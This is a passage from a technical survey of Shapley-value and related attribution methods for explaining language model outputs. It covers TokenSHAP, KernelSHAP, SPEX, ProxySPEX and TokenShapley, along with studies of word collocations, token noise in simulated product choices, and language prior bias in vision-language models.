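Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, also generate a new response for every coalition, but they use a payoff that needs no probabilities. They compare the response $r(S)$ with the response $r(N)$ to the full prompt:

$$v(S) = \text{cosine}\bigl(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\; \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\bigr).$$

TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. The cosine between two such representations is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words.

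This payoff measures overlap in wording, which can differ sharply from agreement in meaning. Suppose the original response is "Marie Curie discovered radium". With plain word counts, the wrong answer "Pierre Curie discovered radium" has a similarity of 0.75 because three of its four words match, while the correct answer "It was Marie Curie" has a similarity of 0.50. A prompt word that only makes the model answer in full sentences could therefore seem more important than one that determines whom the model names.

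The score is also not directly related to the conditional probability of the original response. Under greedy decoding, it does not reflect changes in probability that leave the text the same. Under random sampling, it can show a large effect even when the probabilities barely change, because sampling can produce a different phrasing by chance.

TokenSHAP's scores also differ slightly from Shapley values. The method averages the similarity over sampled coalitions that contain a token, subtracts the average over those that don't, and normalises the results. Applied to all coalitions of the "Paris" game, with probability as the payoff, it would give "capital" 0.4025 − 0.1075 = 0.295 before normalisation, which is its Banzhaf value because each coalition has the same weight. The method always includes the prompts with exactly one token missing. If it uses only those, it ranks the tokens in the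 same order as leave-one-out.

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and checked whether the original words scored higher. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher with TokenSHAP and 0.019 higher when Llama 3 rated the words. They also scored 0.017 higher with random scores, where one would expect a difference near zero. TokenSHAP's difference therefore exceeds the random one by 0.016, about half of the 0.033. An inserted word can also confuse a model and change its response, in which case a high score would be correct.

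### What random answers do to the axioms

When a model samples its answers, the same prompt can produce different texts. Naudot and colleagues work out which Shapley axioms four methods still satisfy despite this randomness. The results below leave out linearity.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new answer at every use | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley formula, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
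| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

With two players, $a$ and $b$, it is easy to see why storing answers restores efficiency. The Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12[v(a) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(ab) - v(b)],$$
$$\phi_b = \tfrac12[v(b) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(ab) - v(a)].$$

The payoff $v(a)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the model answers the prompt for $a$ twice, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the original answer, half the difference, or 0.2, stays in the sum. Caching the first answer to each altered prompt and reusing it makes the two terms equal, so they cancel. Caching also saves time, because with ten players it reduces the number of answers requested from 10,240 to 1,024.

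But a cache only makes the scores consistent with one set of random answers. Another run with an empty cache would produce a different game and different scores, which would also satisfy efficiency. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition brings the scores closer to those for the expected payoff. The leftover terms shrink as the number of answers grows, but they don't reach zero unless the program also reuses the averages.

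The "yes" entries for the null player, like the symmetry guarantee described earlier, depend on measured effects. Without the shared noise of Franceschi and colleagues, even a word that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged will rarely have a measured effect of zero in every coalition. Caching doesn't help, since the prompts with and without the word are cached separately. Symmetry can also fail if the program draws new answers each time it evaluates a coalition. Two players' scores also depend on coalitions that contain both of them, and separate draws for the same coalition can differ even if the players matched in every other comparison.

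The sliding window is a shortcut for long inputs. It computes Shapley values among $w$ neighbouring players while keeping all the others in the prompt, then moves along by one player and repeats. Each player's final score is its average over the windows that contain it. A window of one player gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the input gives the ordinary Shapley value. With $n$ players, the method needs about $2^w(n-w+1)$ answers. For 20 players and a window of three, that is 144 instead of about a million.

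Naudot and colleagues use a game with four players to show that the window breaks two axioms. The coalitions $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are worth 1, all four players together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Their published calculation treats players outside the window as absent, although the algorithm keeps them present. The middle row below follows the algorithm.

| Calculation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Sum |
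|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of two, as published | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Window of two, others present | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |
| Ordinary Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |

Neither window calculation sums to 2, and both give $a$ more than $c$, although the two players have identical effects. They differ only in their place in the list, where $c$ shares a window with $d$ and $a$ doesn't. In a prompt, the window can therefore handle interactions between neighbouring words, but it treats interactions between distant words, such as two mentions of the same name, much as leave-one-out does.

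Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, asking it for a diagnosis from a list of four to ten symptoms. The payoff was again similarity to the original answer, but they measured it with a sentence-embedding model, which represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and so tolerates rewording better than TF-IDF. The cached scores stayed closest to the uncached Shapley scores across different numbers of symptoms. Leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three came in between. The uncached scores, used as the standard, also varied randomly, so some of the disagreement would have appeared even between two runs of the uncached method.

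### When a service hides log-probabilities

Some services withhold probabilities altogether, and others may return them only for tokens that the model generates. Probabilities of generated tokens aren't enough to score a fixed completion, which requires the probabilities of text that the user supplies.

One way around this is to compare the generated texts. TokenSHAP and the experiments with GPT-4.1 mini require only the answers. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) similarly extends SHAP and LIME to tasks where the output is text. In automated and human evaluations on summarisation and question answering, it reports more faithful explanations than the available alternatives, including the models' explanations of their own answers.

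To explain the probability itself, one can estimate it by requesting many answers to each altered prompt. With 100 answers, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.07. This is precise enough to detect large effects when the payoff is a probability. The method works badly for log-probabilities, because rare answers may never appear. "Marie Curie" had a probability of 0.0095 without the clue, so there is a 38% chance that 100 answers would not include it. Its estimated probability would then be zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

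Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so they have to be counted in groups, such as all replies that name Marie Curie. The payoff is then the probability that the model gives that answer in any wording. It doesn't depend on style, and the clue gets credit for the surname as well as the first name. The main drawback is the number of requests, which is 102,400 for ten players and 100 answers per coalition. If a question has a few fixed options, like those in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, grouping is trivial and each answer can be a single token.

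One could also compute the log-probabilities of the hidden model's answer with an open model. This takes little compute and gives a complete table of prompt words by output tokens, but it explains the open model's probabilities, and the hidden model may have relied on different words.

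## How are the scores estimated when there are too many coalitions to run?

A prompt with 20 players has 1,048,576 coalitions, and an exact Shapley calculation requires running the model once for each. In the timings from *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 milliseconds per run. At that speed, 20 players would take about four and a half hours, and 30 players would take more than six months. In practice, people run only a sample of the coalitions, or reduce the number of runs further by making assumptions about how the model behaves.

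### Sampling random orders

A Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the players could join, so one can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) applies this method, known as permutation sampling, to passages in a prompt. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the players.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the players one at a time in that order, running the model after each addition.
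3. Credit each player with the change in payoff when it joins.
4. Repeat for $M$ orders and average each player's changes.

With $n$ players, this takes about $Mn$ runs. The estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders one draws.

The estimate is an ordinary sample mean, as *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) points out, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{M}},$$

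where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of player $i$'s changes across orders. In the "Paris" game, "capital" adds almost nothing in three of the six orders and about 0.6 in the other three, so its standard deviation is 0.29. After 100 orders the standard error is 0.029, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 840 orders. The contribution of "Seine" varies less, and its standard error is already 0.011 after 100 orders.

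The number of players does not appear in the formula. With 20 players, sampling 100 orders takes about 2,000 runs, while running every coalition would take about a million. The choice of payoff matters more, because a few broken fragments can make $s_i$ very large on the log scale.

Running each random order backwards as well removes much of the error. "Capital" adds 0.00 in the order A, B, C and 0.60 in the order C, B, A, for an average of 0.30. The other two pairs of opposite orders average 0.30 and 0.29, so each pair comes very close to the true value of 0.297. This works because an interaction between two words is credited entirely to whichever joins later, and reversing the order credits it to the other word. Only interactions among three or more words still cause error. Katar found that these explain a fairly small part of the variance, so reversing the orders should help with real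 prompts too.

Sampling saves little computation when there are few players. *Shapley Context Pruning* samples 50 orderings of about ten passages, which can take 500 model runs, while the exact calculation for ten passages takes 1,024.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which came out with the original SHAP method in 2017, estimates the same values by regression. It predicts each coalition's payoff by adding up one number per player, and chooses these numbers to minimise the weighted squared error

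$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \neq N} k(S) \Bigl( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Bigr)^2, \qquad k(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\, (n-s)},$$

subject to the constraint $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The weights $k(S)$ form the Shapley kernel. The formula would give the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the regression must match those two payoffs exactly. If the sum covers every other coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

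With three players, the kernel gives the six remaining coalitions equal weight. The best-fitting values for the "Paris" game are again 0.297, 0.182 and 0.412, but they predict the payoffs poorly. For example, they predict that "capital" alone raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.297, but it has no effect. A sum of separate effects can't describe a game with strong interactions, so a poor fit doesn't mean the Shapley values are wrong.

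For longer prompts, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of coalitions. The program draws a coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then a random coalition of that size. With 20 players, about 30% of the draws have exactly one player present or exactly one missing, and only 3% have ten players present. *The Explanation Game* (2019) explains that the sampled coalitions get equal weight in the regression because the sampling already accounts for the kernel.

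*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that this design has the advantage of using every run to estimate every player's score. In permutation sampling, a run contributes only to the scores of the player that has just joined and the one that joins next. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that the method's errors came mostly from random variation, with little systematic bias. These errors shrank faster when each sampled coalition was paired with its complement, the coalition of all the players it leaves out. The software package *shapr* (2025) describes the same pairing, which resembles pairing an order with its reverse in permutation sampling.

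Standard errors are harder to obtain because the estimate is no longer a simple average. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* finds that bootstrapping, which refits the regression to resampled coalitions, gives roughly the same variances as a least-squares formula. The formula needs repeated evaluations of each coalition, so bootstrapping is the natural choice when the payoff is a fixed softmax probability.

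Studies of language models often use small samples. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which examines how adjectives affect five models, used 200 coalitions for 100 features. This gives only about two payoffs for each number the regression estimates, so the scores for a single question must be rough. The paper argues that the sample is large enough to detect the strongest adjectives, and it bases its conclusions on 285 questions. Even with such small samples, the experiments took about 1.4 million runs.

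### Training a network to predict the scores

Sampling must be repeated for every prompt. *FastSHAP* (2021) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to predict Shapley values. The explainer is trained on many inputs to minimise KernelSHAP's squared error, and can then score a new input in a single pass. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a similar estimator for text classifiers became accurate with about 5,000 training examples, though each explained model needs its own estimator.

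*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* adapts FastSHAP to models that generate text from a prompt and an image. It uses the resulting method, Seq2SHAP, to measure how much these models rely on language instead of the image. The players are the question's tokens and regions of the image.

At the start of training, the program samples 512 coalitions for each example from the Shapley kernel, with every second coalition the complement of the one before. It blocks attention to the absent players, runs the model and stores the model's scores for the possible answers. It then computes a KernelSHAP estimate from the stored scores and uses it as the training target. These targets are noisy, but the explainer can average out much of the noise by learning from thousands of examples.

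The explainer is a small transformer, the same type of network as the model. For each token, it takes as input the model's hidden state at the middle layer, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. It also takes one number for the whole example, which measures how far the model's answer is from its answer to the text alone. The explainer outputs a score for each token and averages the scores of tokens that belong to the same player. It then shifts all the players' scores by the same amount so that they add up to the correct total.

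| Method | Seconds per example | Correlation with reference, POPE | Correlation with reference, VLind-Bench-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 coalitions | 23.37 | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP, 850 coalitions | 13.42 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 3.30 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Seq2SHAP | 0.13 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

Seq2SHAP's reported 187-fold speed-up is relative to KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. Seq2SHAP is 26 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, which agrees slightly better with the reference. Its training data included 9,000 questions from one dataset, and those questions alone required 4.6 million runs of the model. With that many runs, KernelSHAP could explain about 3,100 examples at 1,500 coalitions each, or 23,000 at 200. Seq2SHAP therefore makes sense for someone who needs a great many explanations of one model, such as during a search over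 prompts.

The correlations in the table compare only one summary score per example, which combines the average score of the text tokens with that of the image regions. Errors in individual tokens can cancel in these averages, so the two methods could have a correlation of 0.99 and still disagree about which word mattered most.

The paper also checks three Shapley axioms on 32 examples with 802 players in total:

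- **Efficiency:** Seq2SHAP's scores match the required total almost exactly, because the final shift forces them to. KernelSHAP's scores miss a re-evaluated total by 11% on average. Its own constraint also enforces efficiency, so the gap must come from differences between the two evaluations of the total.
- **Null player:** The check looks for players that never changed the payoff by more than 5% of the total in the sampled coalitions, and finds only five. Seq2SHAP gives them an average absolute score of 0.20, in units of the standard deviation of the scores within an example. KernelSHAP gives them 0.17.
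- **Symmetry:** In 38 pairs of players with nearly equal effects, Seq2SHAP's scores differ by 0.19 of the same units and KernelSHAP's by 0.41. One possible reason is that the explainer gives similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states, which smooths out sampling noise.

The paper leaves linearity untested because the test would require training several explainers and combining them.

Agreement with KernelSHAP measures only estimation error. Both methods block attention to absent players and use the same payoff, so they would agree even if both choices were poor. In the earlier game with "France" and "Seine", each removal rule gave different exact Shapley values, and more sampling could not show which ones to use.

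### SPEX: finding a few large interactions

Another way to save runs is to assume that only a few interactions matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this assumption to approximate the model's output for every coalition of up to about 1,000 players. They describe interactions with a Fourier transform, which gives each group of players $T$ the coefficient

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

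A group's Fourier coefficient is half the difference between the average payoff when an even number of its members are present and the average when an odd number are. For "capital" and "France", the averages are 0.3975 and 0.1125, so the coefficient is 0.1425. The Möbius transform from the section on players contains the same information, but unlike the Fourier transform, it can turn small errors in the payoffs into large errors in the interactions.

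Once the coefficients are known, the Shapley values follow from

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For "capital", the coefficients are −0.1475 for the word alone and −0.0025 for all three words, which again gives 0.297.

Calculating the coefficients directly would still require running every coalition. SPEX instead chooses masked prompts that divide the coefficients into bins, and uses the results to calculate the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient, which approximately equals the bin's sum.

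SPEX next finds which group of players that coefficient belongs to. It repeats the runs with a chosen set of players flipped, so that those who were present become absent and vice versa. The bin's total changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's members. Suppose, for example, that there are eight players, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and the coefficient belongs to a single player. SPEX repeats the runs three times, flipping only the players whose first digit is 1, then only those whose middle digit is 1, then only those whose last digit is 1. If the sign changes the first and third times but not the second, the coefficient belongs to player 101, which is player 5.

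Larger groups need more flips, which SPEX chooses using an error-correcting code. The small coefficients in the same bin act as noise and can reverse some of the signs, but the code can still identify the right group. After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other bins that contain it. This can leave another bin with only one large coefficient, so SPEX repeats the process until it can identify no more coefficients.

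The number of runs SPEX needs grows slowly with the length of the prompt. With the settings Kang and colleagues used for their main results, it needs 21,504 masked prompts for 12 to 36 players, 31,488 for 93 to 215, and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. SPEX doesn't help with short prompts, because running every coalition can take fewer runs, as with 12 players, which have only 4,096 coalitions.

Kang and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the model's output for 10,000 random masks per example. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the predictions explain. The players are words in Sentiment (film reviews) and DROP (questions about paragraphs), and sentences in HotpotQA (questions that require several articles).

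| Dataset | Players | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX does best in every row, though its lead over the Banzhaf value shrinks on longer prompts, from 0.49 to 0.10 on HotpotQA. Banzhaf values have an advantage over SHAP here because they come from a regression on random masks, the same kind of data as in the test.

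A negative $R^2$ means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. SHAP's $R^2$ may be negative because its predictions start from the wrong level. In the "Paris" game, adding the Shapley values to the baseline of 0.01 gives an $R^2$ of 0.34. Lowering all the predictions by 0.20 raises it to 0.76, the same as for the Banzhaf value, without changing any word's share. Sampling error probably also lowers SHAP's $R^2$ on the longest prompts. The test therefore measures how well each method reconstructs the model's output, which differs from how accurately it estimates Shapley values.

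### ProxySPEX: a cheaper model of the model

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by also assuming that interactions among many inputs build on interactions among fewer. For example, if three words have a large joint coefficient, some of the pairs among them should have large coefficients too. To check this, they took the groups with the largest coefficients that SPEX found in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, and removed one member at a time from each group. On average, the smaller group was also among those with the largest coefficients over 80% of the time.

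ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks that keep each player with probability one half. It then trains a proxy model, made of gradient-boosted trees, to predict the results from the masks alone. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. A tree might first split on whether "France" is present, then split one of the branches on whether "capital" is present. Trees find larger interactions by extending smaller ones in this way, which suits the assumed hierarchy.

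The Fourier coefficients of a decision tree can be calculated exactly without running the language model again. ProxySPEX adds them up across the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the predictions on film reviews and captioned images.

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ players, or roughly 4,100 to 16,400 for 256 words. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Fitting the trees also takes time, so ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast on film reviews with a small classifier and five times as fast on captioned images with a larger model.

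The tests covered film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 players. ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more accurate than the LASSO, a regression that gives each player a separate effect and ignores interactions. SPEX was often no more accurate than the LASSO with so few runs, so its strong results in the previous table depended on having tens of thousands of runs per prompt.

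The hierarchy assumption can fail. Butler and colleagues built an artificial game from ten random groups of five players, with no interactions among fewer than five players, and the trees predicted it poorly. An instruction that takes effect only when five separate conditions all hold might cause the same problem.

Converting the coefficients into Shapley values is also risky because the proxy has to extrapolate. With 256 players, almost every random mask keeps between 96 and 160 of them, but only about a quarter of the Shapley weight falls on coalitions of those sizes. The rest falls on smaller and larger coalitions, including nearly empty and nearly complete prompts. A high $R^2$ on random masks doesn't show that the proxy is accurate there. The same data support Banzhaf values much more directly, because Banzhaf values weight all coalitions equally, as random masking does.

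*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates leave-one-out scores by treating the removal of a token as a gradual change, fading the token out by reducing the attention it receives. The paper assumes that the model responds smoothly enough to this fading, a property it calls stability, and proves that the number of runs needed for all the scores then depends only on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. Tests on a small Llama model were consistent with this assumption. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations.

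### TokenShapley: exact values for a different predictor

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a predictor whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. The method stores each token in a source document with an embedding of the text before it in the same sentence. To explain a token in the model's answer, it embeds the question and the answer so far, then finds the most similar stored embeddings, called the "nearest neighbours". The payoff is 1 if a vote among the tokens stored with these neighbours selects the token in the answer, and 0 otherwise.

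All their experiments use a single neighbour. Suppose the answer contains "Curie", and the three most similar stored contexts, from nearest to farthest, precede the tokens "Curie", "Becquerel" and "Curie". The predictor gives the right answer whenever the nearest token still present is "Curie". The Shapley values are 5/6 for the first "Curie", −1/6 for "Becquerel" and 1/3 for the second "Curie", which sum to 1.

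The calculation is fast because a token matters only when no nearer token is present. An algorithm can sort the tokens by similarity and count the coalitions in which each token changes the result, without listing every coalition. The time grows with the square of the number of tokens when the method uses several neighbours, and linearly when it uses one.

The method is fast, but its scores no longer explain the model's conditional probabilities. The predictor's answer is either right or wrong, so a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.36 looks the same as one with 0.99. Removing a token also deletes only its own entry in the store, and the embeddings of later tokens still reflect it, so the method never tests what the model would do without that token.

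The method can also give positive credit only to a token that matches the token in the answer, because adding any other token to the store can't help the predictor. In the "Paris" game, "capital", "Seine" and "France" could therefore never receive positive credit for "Paris". The method can find where an answer appears in a document, but it can't credit the clues from which a model inferred it.

Xiao and colleagues mostly tested it on finding sources. In two benchmarks, people had marked which passage supported certain words in an answer. The main competing method picks the source tokens whose hidden states are most similar to those of the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including both the competing method's published results and the results Xiao and colleagues got when they ran it.

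| Benchmark and model | Similarity, published | Similarity, rerun | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, Mistral | 89.95 | 80.73 | 92.20 |
| QuoteSum, Yi | 89.24 | 75.59 | 91.27 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Mistral | 77.71 | 71.28 | 84.77 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Yi | 77.61 | 61.54 | 84.77 |

The abstract reports improvements of 11% to 23%, which match the gaps to the rerun results. Against the published results, the improvement is about two points on QuoteSum and seven on Verifiability-Granular.

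On two other tests, TokenShapley roughly tied with ContextCite, a method that removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the changes in the answer's log-probability. Both methods found every value in a list of random keys and values, a task that a simple text search also solves. On Natural Questions, which tests finding the sentences that answer a question, TokenShapley had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.417, and ContextCite scored 0.412 with 256 samples.

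Only the test on news summaries measured the effect on the model's own probabilities. Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences and recorded how much the log-probability of the original summary fell. It fell by 1.01 with Llama 3 and 1.33 with Mistral for TokenShapley, and by 1.38 and 1.48 for ContextCite with 64 samples. Xiao and colleagues note that ContextCite directly optimises this measure, which helps to explain its lead. But of the five measures, this one also tests most directly what drove the model's output, and ContextCite's rough estimate from 64 runs of the real model did better on it than TokenShapley's exact Shapley values for a substitute.

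## Which inputs have been found to drive completions?

Attribution studies have traced completions to familiar word pairs, repeated words, answer instructions and, in models that also take images as input, the common-sense answer suggested by the question. Their numbers are hard to compare because each study chose its own players, payoff and removal rule. Some measured the model's conditional probabilities, while others measured the text it generated or its success at a task.

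### Familiar pairs and repeated words

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) measured how much each earlier token affects the next word predicted by a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an open language model. They used a single run of the model, without Shapley values or altered prompts.

The network's layers mix information from all the tokens, but Oh and Schuler keep track of each token's part. Attention takes a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its output splits into one term per token. Other layers contain curved or kinked functions, which they replace with the tangent line at the value the function received. The logits $z$ then split exactly into

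$$z = \sum_k z'_k + b,$$

where $z'_k$ is the contribution of token $k$ and $b$ collects the terms that belong to no particular token. To ablate a token, they subtract its contribution from the logits and apply the softmax. The token's score is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the next word.

The sum is exact, but the ablated probabilities can differ from what the model would produce without the token. Suppose a unit of the network outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1.5)$, and both inputs equal 1. The method splits the output of 0.5 into 1 for each input and −1.5 for the remainder. Subtracting the contribution of $a$ leaves −0.5, but without $a$ the unit would output 0. The method also keeps the attention weights that the model computed with the token present. The method is closest to leave-one-out with a log-probability payoff.

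Oh and Schuler then examined what the most influential words had in common. They took the highest-scoring earlier word for each of 162,882 predicted words in a collection of English news, conversations and other texts, and fitted a single regression to all of these scores. Collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, improved the fit most. For example, "wedding" helps predict "groom", and "medical" helps predict "hospital".

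| Predictor, in order of entry | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The two words are often neighbours | 6,151 |
| The two words often occur in the same document | 3,195 |
| A grammatical dependency links the words | 1,982 |
| The words refer to the same person or thing | 26 |

Each predictor gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained, so the later figures may understate how much grammar and reference matter on their own.

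In a second test, the highest-scoring words had a grammatical link to the predicted word 56% of the time, compared with 29% for random words from the same sentence. The figure was above 80% for compounds and for adjectives with their nouns, which are often collocations. It still reached 70% for verbs and their direct objects, which are much weaker collocations, so collocation alone doesn't explain the results.

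When the model predicted a singular proper noun that referred back to something, the highest-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention 61% of the time, compared with 23% for simply guessing the most recent word of the same type. For personal pronouns, the figures were 27% for the highest-scoring word and 37% for the guess. Repetition explained much of the result for names, because names often recur word for word and an earlier copy strongly raises the probability of the next one, whereas a pronoun rarely repeats the name it stands for.

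These results cover one small model and only the top-scoring word for each prediction. Later studies have also tested models trained to follow instructions and computed payoffs for many combinations of words.

### Prices and answer letters in simulated choices

Market researchers increasingly ask language models to choose between products as a customer would. *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values* (Mohammadi, 2024) reported that tokens with little information had a disproportionate influence on such choices, an effect it called token noise, based on a choice experiment and a test of cognitive biases. A version rewritten in November 2026, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), tested for this effect in four open models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B.

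In one question, the model must choose between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta and answer with a single letter. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while flight B costs $350 and takes two. The payoff is the log-odds of "A" against "B", and the players are the prompt's 49 words, values, separate punctuation marks and line breaks. Mohammadi estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the players, replacing each absent word with an underscore.

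To summarise the scores, Mohammadi adds up the absolute Shapley values of the two prices and two travel times and divides by the total for all players. For Muse Glimmer, this "attribute share" was 11.2%, only slightly above the 8.2% that four of the 49 players would get if credit were split equally. Across 16 versions of the flight question, the instruction on how to answer received a median of about 40% of Muse Glimmer's credit. The attribute share was below half in every such game, across four models and 48 questions about flights, hotels and phones.

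This doesn't mean that the models ignored the products. In ten of the flight questions, one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other. All four models gave the better flight a probability above 0.9 every time. The individual scores for Muse Glimmer help to explain how both results can be true:

| Word | Shapley value | Effect when added to underscores alone | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
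| "$200" (A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" before the second flight | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |

Positive numbers favour flight A. In the complete prompt, "2 hours" has a larger effect than the "B." in the instruction. But when underscores replace the rest of the prompt, a price or time means little, while a lone "B." makes the answer "B" much more likely, perhaps by repetition. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so much of the credit for the instruction reflects the change from a row of underscores to a recognisable question, and is weak evidence of how the model compares two flights. Mohammadi also cautions that credit for the wording isn't an error in itself, since any question needs some wording.

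In a second game, the players are ten small edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or adding a blank line, and a $150 change in the price of flight A. Every coalition is therefore a complete question that a researcher might have written, not a broken prompt. The 11 players form only 2,048 coalitions, so Mohammadi could compute exact Shapley values. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more absolute credit than the price change on half of the 16 questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more on three quarters of the questions.

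This is better evidence of token noise, because a customer's choice shouldn't depend on a blank line. Even four invisible characters (zero-width spaces) raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, which reversed its preferred answer.

Mohammadi also tested a common marketing device by inserting "only" before the $200 price. With the original wording, this raised the probability from 0.438 to 0.531. But the effect depended on the rest of the wording, so someone who tested a single version could have found either an increase or a decrease. Across the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce, "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248.

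An input can also have a large effect but receive little credit. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer." lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing flight A from 0.915 to 0.562, but the sentence received only 1% of the credit. It seems to have acted mainly by changing how the model responded to the other words. With the sentence added, prices and times received 34% of the task's credit, up from 21%.

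### Answers that ignore the image

A model that reads images may answer from common sense without using the picture. Asked about the colour of a green banana, for example, it may say "yellow". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* measures this language prior bias with a payoff based on the model's text-only answer:

$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S).$$

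Here $p_{\text{text}}$ is the distribution over the possible answers when the model is given no image, and $p_S$ is the distribution when only the players in $S$ are present. The players are again the question's tokens and regions of the image, and attention to absent players is blocked. A player with a positive share moves the answer towards the one the model would give without the image.

Suppose the text-only answer is "true" with probability 0.9, the baseline gives 0.5, and the full input gives 0.2. The two divergences are 0.37 and 1.15, so the shares must add up to −0.78. The negative total means that the question and the image together moved the model away from its text-only answer.

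The paper combines the shares into one score per question, called LPB. It averages the shares of the text tokens and those of the image regions separately, then computes

$$\text{LPB} = \bar\phi_{\text{text}} - \left[\ln\bigl(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_{\text{image}}}\bigr) - \ln 2\right].$$

If the −0.78 is split equally among ten text tokens and 16 image regions, both averages are −0.03 and LPB is about −0.045. The term in brackets hardly distinguishes an image that overrides the text-only answer, which it should credit, from one that agrees with it, which it should largely ignore. Across nine models, the term differed by only 0.009 on average from a hard cut-off at zero, which is possible only if the image average was within 0.1 of zero for at least four fifths of the answers. For such small values, the term is roughly half the image average, whether that average is positive or negative. The hard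 cut-off ranked the answers almost identically, so the text tokens probably account for most of the differences in LPB.

The main test used VLind-Bench-LP, a set of images that contradict common sense, each with a statement to judge as true or false. Across 7,578 answers from nine models, LPB had a rank correlation of −0.568 with correctness. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of answers with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one (the AUROC) was 0.835. Within single models, the correlation ranged from −0.17 to −0.73.

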